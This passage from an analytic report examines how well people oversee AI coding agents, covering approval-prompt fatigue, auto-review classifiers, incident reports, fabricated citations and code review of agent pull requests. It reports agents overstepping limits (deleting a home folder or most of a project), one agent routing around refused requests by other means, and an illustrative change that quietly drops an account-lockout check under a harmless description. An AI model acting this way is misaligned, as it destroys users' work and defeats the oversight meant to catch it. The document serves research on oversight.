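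Even if fatigue explains the whole drop in the catch rate, it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers early in their sessions still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A break after every few prompts might at best bring everyone back to that early catch rate of about 17%. The other misses must have other causes, such as habits from earlier work, the rarity of dangerous requests, or not understanding the command.

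### How far the result carries over

The sample is large enough that chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The bigger doubts concern the design.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may reasonably have concluded that a command to delete a stranger's test files didn't matter. The laboratory setting influenced some participants in the browser-warning studies too, so 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on code they care about. But people who know they're being evaluated may take more care than usual, and real dangerous requests are often less obvious than the planted ones.

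It's also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, which Willison transcribed, calls them paid developers. A developer should recognise a command that erases a disk, but someone who mainly tests apps by using them might not.

Each person saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone occasionally notices a dangerous command or a few careful people nearly always do. The difference matters a lot to a company deciding whom to trust with its live database. In an earlier article, Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

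Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused. Suppose they refused 3%, the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, would be about 0.8, and asking them to be stricter would mostly block good work. If they refused only one harmless request in 1,000, their d′ would be about 2.0, and asking them to be stricter would help.

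Finally, Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The case for that decision is stronger if people catch fewer dangerous requests. A vendor can influence such a result without misreporting anything, for instance by choosing commands that its classifier handles well. *Shall We Approve?* found that 62.7% of the dangerous tasks in one of its test sets still ended in harm with Claude Code's classifier doing the checking. The 89% should therefore not be read as a catch rate for dangerous requests in general.

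The same caution applies to the 13.6% figure for people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people without a software background blocked 59.6% of overreach when they approved each action separately, but the requests were in plain language and 7 of the 18 were overreach. The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is too large to attribute to any one of these differences, but it suggests that people can do much better under other conditions.

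Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users have something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This makes it less likely that the experiment's artificial setting fully explains its result. But users chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a standing rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

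### What approval rates and settings reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, or 93% according to Anthropic's earlier article. That rate doesn't by itself show the same failure on a larger scale, as figures from OpenAI illustrate.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI describes an AI model that reviews requests from Codex to act outside its sandbox. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The model approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. It approves nearly everything in ordinary use because nearly everything is acceptable, not because it is careless. In a test with invented cases of overreach and other overeager behaviour, it stopped 90.3%.

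Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also makes it plausible that most approvals, including most careless ones, do no lasting harm. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, an AI model made these classifications, and reversible actions can still do damage.

People's settings are more informative because they reflect a choice to stop being asked. In Claude Code, an allow-rule lets every command that matches a pattern run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, but does not make clear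 whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule.

Even a rule that allows only Python commands lets an agent run any instructions, including ones that delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues report that among OpenAI's own staff, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with the word python. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards switched off.

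Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is better evidence of frustration than the approval rate, but it doesn't prove carelessness. Someone may sensibly switch off the prompts because the agent is working in a sealed-off copy of a project. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions that start without prompts run in such a copy. The Python rules are harder to defend, since a developer who only wanted to run the project's tests could have allowed just that command.

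These settings also distort the approval rate, because a command that a rule allows never produces a prompt. The users most tired of prompts may be missing from the data entirely, so it would be wrong to apply the 97% to everything agents do.

Experienced users rely less on permission prompts but still supervise the agent. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions by users rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed, rather than approving each action.

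That is plausible, but watching an agent doesn't replace a check before it acts, because a command may delete a folder before anyone notices. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons.

### Reports of damaged, deleted and leaked files

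To see what happens when these safeguards fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

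Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them, and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Of the cases where the reports made clear whether the damage could be repaired, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

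Zhong and colleagues identified user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. A report could fall into both groups. So in most of these 105 reports, the user had no chance to catch a dangerous request because the agent didn't ask for permission.

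This limits what the experiment shows, because a better prompt would not have helped people who had switched prompts off, unless it had persuaded them to keep prompts on. Zhong and colleagues argue that it might have, because they think excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. One report describes a milder version of the problem, in which a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

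The figures of 80 and 31 are a rough guide to how review fails, but the reports can't show how often any of this happens. People rarely post about dangerous requests they refused, and those who approved one by mistake may be too embarrassed to report it. Leaks are especially likely to be missing, because the victim may never notice. In 8% of the cases where the researchers could tell what the user knew, the affected user remained unaware, and security researchers reported those cases.

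### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Some interviewees described fatigue from permission requests. One had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. A third interviewee read and approved requests manually and called it exhausting.

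Many respondents described something between reading everything and approving everything. About a third (33.6%) skim requests, 31.8% check which file a request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or title. Three-quarters (76.6%) say they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Dividing attention this way is sensible if most requests are harmless.

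However, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. One possible explanation is that people have to notice a request is dangerous before they can decide to read it carefully, and the danger is hard to notice when every prompt looks alike. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

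The seeded test counted a refusal as a success, but in real use the agent may reach the same result with a different command. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

In a larger survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues treat this as a habit rather than a mistake, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. That reasoning applies less well to sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

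Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how casually they approve actions. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the casual approval came first, and some developers may have learned about the problems by causing one.

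Developers who review code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions either. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. But developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve without close review destructive commands and requests to read secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it may also be that cautious people both inspect diffs and review requests closely.

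## Can people tell whether a source is real and says what the AI claims?

A developer checking the security advisory cited in an agent's memo has four things to judge: whether the advisory exists, whether details such as its title, author, date and link are right, whether it supports what the memo claims, and whether it is trustworthy, given who wrote it and whether something newer has replaced it. A real advisory with a correct link may still be about a different library, which is easy to miss if the developer checks only that the memo has a source.

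*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. One litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which doesn't exist. An attorney attached the name of one real case to the reference number of another. Another attorney cited a real Pennsylvania ruling for a point about defamation that the ruling never makes. Anyone with a legal database could find the first two errors in a minute, but finding the third requires reading the ruling.

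### How often people look

People rarely open the sources that an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to results pages that had one.

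Many of those searches probably didn't call for a check, since few people need a source for an actor's age. The measurement was also rough, because the researchers collected the result pages in April, after the searches had taken place, and counted clicks on only the first three sources. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be very low.

Students who had a reason to check did so more often, but not by much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. Students checked references most often with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots,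 and hovers and clicks don't show whether a student read the name of a source on the screen.

People describe themselves as more careful than the browsing data suggests. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verify answers some, but not all, of the time. Both can be true, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say "sometimes", and a separate web search also counts as checking.

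Warren and colleagues also tested whether seeing that an answer has sources helps people judge its accuracy. They showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong. One wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. People rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and the right ones 3.78. Adding source icons made no reliable difference to these ratings. Nobody could open a source in a screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether checking sources works, but it does show how little people can tell from the answer alone.

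### Fabricated citations that expert reviewers missed

Even academic peer reviewers, who know the field and have agreed to scrutinise the paper, can let fabricated citations through. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, had found the citations by scanning 4,841 accepted papers and having people check what its software flagged.

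Some of the fakes were crude. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Ansari classified 66 of the 100 fakes as completely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. The most troublesome fakes for a careful reader had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper. A reviewer who clicked the link would see a real paper and might look no further.

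Reviewers missed all 100 of these citations, so the sample can't show how often reviewers catch fakes. Nobody counted the fakes that reviewers noticed or the papers they rejected because of them.

It's also doubtful that many reviewers looked. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers about citations. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so the true share who don't check thoroughly may be higher. Reviewers may assume that the authors have checked the references. Of all respondents, 91.5% said accuracy was mainly the authors' responsibility, yet 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries into their own papers without checking them.

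Fake references are so rare that it is understandable if reviewers don't look for them. The papers that Xu and colleagues studied averaged 39 references. At that rate, the papers GPTZero scanned contained about 190,000 references, and roughly one in 1,900 was a known fake. A reviewer with six papers would see about 230 references and most likely no fakes. The NeurIPS case is therefore better evidence that reviewers don't check references than that they can't recognize fakes.

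A reviewer who reads only the reference list sees few signs that a reference is fabricated. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found fabricated references in 295 of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences. Most of the 295 had only one or two, among dozens of genuine references. They think only someone who knows the cited work's speciality is likely to notice. Fabricated references can also look genuine. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early study of ChatGPT by Walters and Wilder, in which the fabricated citations always named real journals and included a link more often (18%) than the real ones did (5%).

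Fake references are quickly becoming more common. Sakai and colleagues found 20 papers containing them from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, which found a fabricated reference in 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Neither study can prove that AI wrote any particular fake, but the timing makes AI the likely cause.

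### How GhostCite's lookup narrowed 2.2 million references

Checking whether a paper exists takes little judgment, so a program can do most of it. Xu and colleagues built one and ran it on 56,381 papers published at eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025.

The program splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue. It then searches for the title in a store of earlier results, then in academic databases and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the program searches again. The program accepts the reference if the closest title it finds is more than 90% similar to the cited one, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. It flags all other references for people to check.

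| Result | References |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the papers | 2,199,409 |
| Flagged by the program | 2,530 |
| Flagged, but a website or other non-academic source | 490 |
| Flagged, but a valid academic reference | 1,301 |
| Flagged and confirmed to have wrong details | 136 |
| Flagged and confirmed to be untraceable | 603 |

People confirmed 739 of the flagged references, or 29%, as invalid. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to check them all, with at least two independent checks of each. At that pace, checking all 2.2 million references by hand would have taken them about 72 years. Ordinary references are easier to check than flagged ones, but even at ten times the speed, the work would have taken about seven years.

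The program probably missed some fakes. The team checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found no invalid ones, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, and 0.75% of 2.2 million is more than 16,000. The program also compares only titles, so it accepts a reference with a real title and invented authors. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their count as a likely lower bound.

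Not every invalid reference is invented by an AI. Sixteen papers cited the well-known work AugMix under the wrong title, apparently because the "cite" button on a popular review website supplied that title. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%, even though ChatGPT was released in the middle of that period. In 2025, the share rose to 1.61%.

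### Lookups that raise false alarms

A lookup can also flag real references as fake. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. He withdrew that result in November. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), he explains that his software had read the references from PDF files and often copied extra text onto the end of a valid identifier, which made it look broken. None of the 939 citations it had marked as phantoms were fabricated.

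He then repeated the audit using the authors' original source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first version of the software had raised hundreds of false alarms and missed all 13, nine of which were in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

Badalova and Mayr tested five publicly available tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found something wrong with 33. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

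| Tool | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its warnings did not help identify bad references in this test. This may be because it was built for papers in one conference's format. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, so the tools could easily rank differently in another test.

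The false-block rates matter more than they seem to because fabricated references are so rare. Suppose RefChecker examined 10,000 references, of which 14 were fabricated, as in İlter's corrected audit. At the rates in the table, it would catch nearly all 14 but also flag about 5,000 good references. Anyone reviewing that list would soon start dismissing the warnings, as prescribers do with drug alerts. GhostCite's program flagged only about one reference in 870, probably because it searched several places before flagging a reference.

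Counting the flagged references in each paper is an easy way to reduce false alarms. Sakai and colleagues found fabricated references in only about 5% of papers with one flag, but in 77% of papers with four or more. Errors in reading a PDF are scattered fairly randomly, while someone who pastes in an AI's reference list tends to paste in several fakes. But checking only papers with four or more flags would have missed 236 of the 295 papers with fabricated references.

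### Asking a language model instead

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for checking databases. Xu and colleagues tested 13 language models released between December 2024 and September 2025, giving each one 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by calling nearly everything fake. It caught all 50 invalid references but accepted only six of the valid ones.

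The researchers gave the models web search through a third-party service, but they concede that this may not have activated the companies' full search tools. The models may therefore have relied largely on their training data.

Newer results are much better. In *CiteCheck*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to sort physics references into correct, slightly wrong and fabricated. The models were right 56% to 75% of the time without web search and 74% to 83% with it. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

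Their own system did best, at 88.9%. It looks up the closest real publication, then asks a model to compare that record with the reference. On a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, it scored 98 out of 100 for fabricated references but 82 for slightly wrong ones. The remaining difficulty is mostly telling a harmless variation, such as a shortened list of authors, from a real mistake.

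These tests may be easier than real cases, because a language model wrote the fakes on request and 85% of the original references were on one well-indexed website. Another tool that combines a model with a database also did well on the 100 fabrications from NeurIPS. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that it marked 66 as likely fabrications and 28 as partly wrong, and missed six. That set contained no correct references, so the result doesn't show how often the tool would wrongly flag one. Comparing two records is also a much narrower task than deciding whether an agent's action is safe, so these results are only weak evidence for AI reviewers in general.

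### What a lookup settles and what still needs reading

A lookup comes closer to settling whether a source exists than to settling any of the other three judgments. If it finds a matching record, the source is almost certainly real, but if it finds nothing, the source may be fabricated or the database may be incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine legal citations that were missing from a free database of US court rulings. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 66% of them fabricated, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere before deciding, called 25% fabricated. This check is much easier in Canada, which has one free database of court judgments that is nearly complete for recent decades.

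A lookup can also settle most questions about details, but only if it compares all of them. Nine of the 13 fabrications in İlter's audit blended real and invented elements. Two had the correct identifier of the real paper they distorted, so an identifier check would have confirmed them. One of these cited the well-known paper Self-Refine, with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. İlter found the rest by reviewing verdicts that an AI model had prepared on the doubtful entries.

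To check whether a source supports a claim, a person or an AI has to read the text, because a database record doesn't contain the answer. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and gave AI agents search tools to find them. An agent running GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of claims that misrepresented a ruling, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbering. Only about 41% of its flags were correct. When Claude Code ran Opus 4.8, 76% of its flags were correct, but it found only 63% of the errors.

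So a model can do a useful first reading, and newer models will probably do it better. For now, a lawyer who relied on either agent would miss some false claims or waste time on accurate ones. The agents also found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs, which lawyers had written before chatbots existed.

Trustworthiness is the hardest thing to check with a database. Some of it is on record, such as whether a journal has retracted an article or a later court has overturned a ruling, but the free US database that Liu and colleagues used doesn't show whether a ruling is still good law. The rest depends on what the reader needs. Among the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, some thought one credible source was enough, while another wanted "at least 10 good sources". A vendor's advisory might be an adequate source on which version fixes a flaw, but a poor one on whether the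 vendor's product is safer than a competitor's.

### Putting the passage next to the claim

If people have to read a source to check whether it supports a claim, designers can at least shorten the reading. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts from a source to a link alone. One liked seeing "exactly which part was taken from the source". Another said the extra work of checking would put her off if she were in a rush.

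In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built an interface of this kind for answers based on scientific papers. When a reader clicks on a sentence, the system splits it into separate claims. It shows how many passages support or contradict each claim, and then the passages themselves. Another click opens the original paper at the passage. If a passage merely cites another study, the reader can often open the relevant part of that study too.

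The researchers tested the new interface on 15 graduate and medical students, who each spent ten minutes checking one claim with it and ten minutes checking another with a tool for chatting with the same papers. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A marker who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.0 out of 5 with the new interface and 2.9 with the chat tool. The students also correctly answered 51% of questions about the evidence with the new interface and 17% with the chat tool, though the researchers had picked those questions using the new interface, which gave it an advantage.

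This is encouraging, since the chat tool was a stronger comparison than the ordinary links most people get. But the students had been told to examine a single claim for ten minutes, which hardly anyone does with a search result. The experiment therefore shows that passages help people who are already checking, but leaves open whether they lead others to start, though a passage that is visible without a click should at least remove one reason not to.

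Letting an AI model choose the passages, as this interface does, creates another risk. If the model misses a paragraph that contradicts the claim, the reader sees only supporting passages and has less reason to open the paper. It's safer if the software copies passages word for word from the original document and shows the text around them. This prevents the model from making up evidence, though it can still choose passages badly.

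### Synthetic images and recordings

People are no better at judging images, voices and video by eye or ear. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers and found that people told real from synthetic media correctly about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing, and generators have improved since then. Signed provenance gives people a record to check instead. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of where a file came from and how it has changed, along with a cryptographic signature that stops matching if anyone tampers with the file or the record. But many websites remove this record when someone uploads a picture, and a screenshot never had it, so a missing signature proves very little. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that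 the caption is true. Someone can still post a genuine, correctly signed photograph of a flood with a caption that names the wrong city.

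## Can reviewers spot a subtle flaw in a code change?

A lookup can settle whether a citation exists, but no database lists what a code change is supposed to do, so someone has to read it. In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change before it joins the main codebase. The author submits it as a *pull request*, which bundles the edited lines with a title and a short description. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises them, and someone then merges or rejects the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists finding defects as only one purpose of code review, along with improving the code, spreading knowledge of it and sharing responsibility for it. A reviewer can do the other three well and still miss a defect.

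Reviewers catch security problems. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and PHP, two large open-source projects, and found that reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. But comments show only what reviewers noticed, so researchers have to know where the flaws are to measure what reviewers miss.

### A tidy change that removes a safety check

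Suppose the agent at the online shop has replaced the password library and submits this change to the login code. The change removes the lines marked with a minus sign and adds the line marked with a plus sign.

```
  def log_in(email, password):
      account = find_account(email)
-     if account.failed_attempts >= 5:
-         return "Account locked"
-     if not old_library.check(password, account.hash):
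+     if not new_library.verify(password, account.hash):
          account.failed_attempts += 1
          return "Wrong password"
      account.failed_attempts = 0
      return "Welcome"
```

The agent describes this change as "Switch to the new password library and simplify login". All the tests pass, because customers with the right password still get in and customers with the wrong one don't. But the first two deleted lines locked an account after five wrong guesses. Without them, an attacker can keep guessing indefinitely.

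Every remaining line is correct. The code still counts failed attempts, so the protection appears to be in place. A reviewer who notices the deletion might assume it is harmless because the new library limits guesses itself, or because the shop now blocks repeated attempts before they reach this code. Nobody can tell from the change alone whether either is true.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

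In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, a 160-line code change to review that let users register for a web service. They had planted two flaws in it. If the database reported an error, the code wrote the user's login details to a log file, where the wrong people might read them. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

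The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two of those also got a checklist. One got a general checklist with 22 items, and the other got one with seven items chosen to fit this change and its flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
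|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues write that asking people to focus on security made them eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares how many people found a flaw for each person who didn't. Of the 33 reviewers without instructions, 8 (24%) found at least one flaw, compared with 84 (72%) of the 117 with instructions. The share who found a flaw therefore roughly tripled, which is still a large increase for a few lines of instructions.

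The checklists had no statistically significant benefit. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but if reviewers only needed reminding, a list that nearly pointed out the flaws should have helped them a lot.

Their explanations suggest why it didn't. People without instructions most often said they missed the log flaw because they had concentrated on something other than security. One admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The instruction helps with that. The people who missed MD5 despite the instruction mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience. One person with a checklist judged MD5 a good choice. A checklist can remind someone to check the password protection, but it can't help much if they don't know which methods are weak.

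Part of the gain could also come from reviewers objecting to code more readily. Braz and colleagues counted whether reviewers identified the two planted flaws, so general suspicion wouldn't have been enough. But they didn't count how often reviewers objected to harmless code, so we don't know how many false alarms came with the extra catches.

I would expect the effect to shrink in daily use.

Participants read the instruction once, just before a single review. If a company printed "remember security" on every pull request, people would stop noticing it, as they do with other repeated messages. Making a particular person responsible for a security review of the riskiest changes is more promising, because if every reviewer assumes that someone else is checking security, nobody checks it. Three participants without instructions said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their job, and one of them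 assumed "there would be some separate security assessment".

Deliberately planted flaws have passed review by experienced programmers, so an ordinary reading offers weak protection against an author who means to deceive.

### Who reviews the change, and who seems to have written it

Whether a flaw is caught also depends heavily on the reviewer. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers didn't necessarily do better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some probably found more partly because they were readier to object to any code. Adding reviewers might raise the catch rate, but as Braz and colleagues point out, needing several people for each piece of code can make manual review too expensive to be practical.

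An author's apparent seniority can also affect how reviewers rate code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The study randomly varied whether the author appeared to be a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether the author had used AI. Engineers rated the same code as slightly lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author appeared to be junior. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference, though some engineers may not have noticed the disclosure.

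The job title had a small effect on how the engineers rated the code's security. Although it's reasonable to expect better code from a senior engineer, the engineers could read the code themselves, and a job title doesn't make a bug less dangerous. The experiment doesn't show whether the job title changed how many bugs people found. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through, the researchers began requiring at least one.

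*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while labelling the author as human or AI had no clear effect. It seems that people often assume code they can't follow is correct.

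This is a problem for anyone reviewing large changes from agents. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who answered the question, 47% said they encountered overly large pull requests at least half the time. Asked how this had changed since people began writing code with AI, 60% said it happened more often and 13% less often.

### Reviewers approve more agent code as they gain experience

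Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. These reviewers submitted a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by how experienced the reviewer was at the time and divided them into ten groups.

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
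|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews only commented, without approving the change or formally asking for another version. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Comparing the two extremes makes the shift look as large as possible. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose by 6.7 points. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

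Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they also consider two others. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that they could trust the agents, or they may have had too much to review and approved changes to clear the backlog. The median wait between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing queue, though longer waits weren't reliably associated with more approvals.

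The code may also have improved. Companies updated all four main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. If the agents were making fewer mistakes, reviewers should have approved more of their work.

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Approval rose much more with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, though the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. Among people who had reviewed several agents' code, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex also rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Separate improvements to each agent would be unlikely to produce such similar increases. However, the comparison is small, and approval of a fourth agent, Cursor, appeared to fall.

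In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often than people's. Greater leniency towards everyone wouldn't explain this reversal. Either habituation or better agents could explain it, because each would raise approval for agents alone, so the comparison doesn't help us choose between them.

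The fall in comments is ambiguous too. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. Comments could fall even then, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on and an approval usually needs less explanation than a request for changes. The rise in approvals and the fall in comments may therefore partly reflect the same trend. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which uses data from the same collection of agent pull requests, notes that someone may have read and approved a change without commenting.

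Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. This can be consistent with the findings of Yu and colleagues, whose reviewers also approved agents' work less often than people's at first. Their caution may have worn off with experience, or they may have had good reason to relax it. A seeded test could distinguish these explanations by placing equally bad pull requests early and late in a reviewer's experience and comparing the catch rates.

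### Did thinner review lead to more repairs?

If reviewers let more flaws through, more fixes should be needed later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The study's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

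By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and each reviewer handled roughly twice as many as before. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

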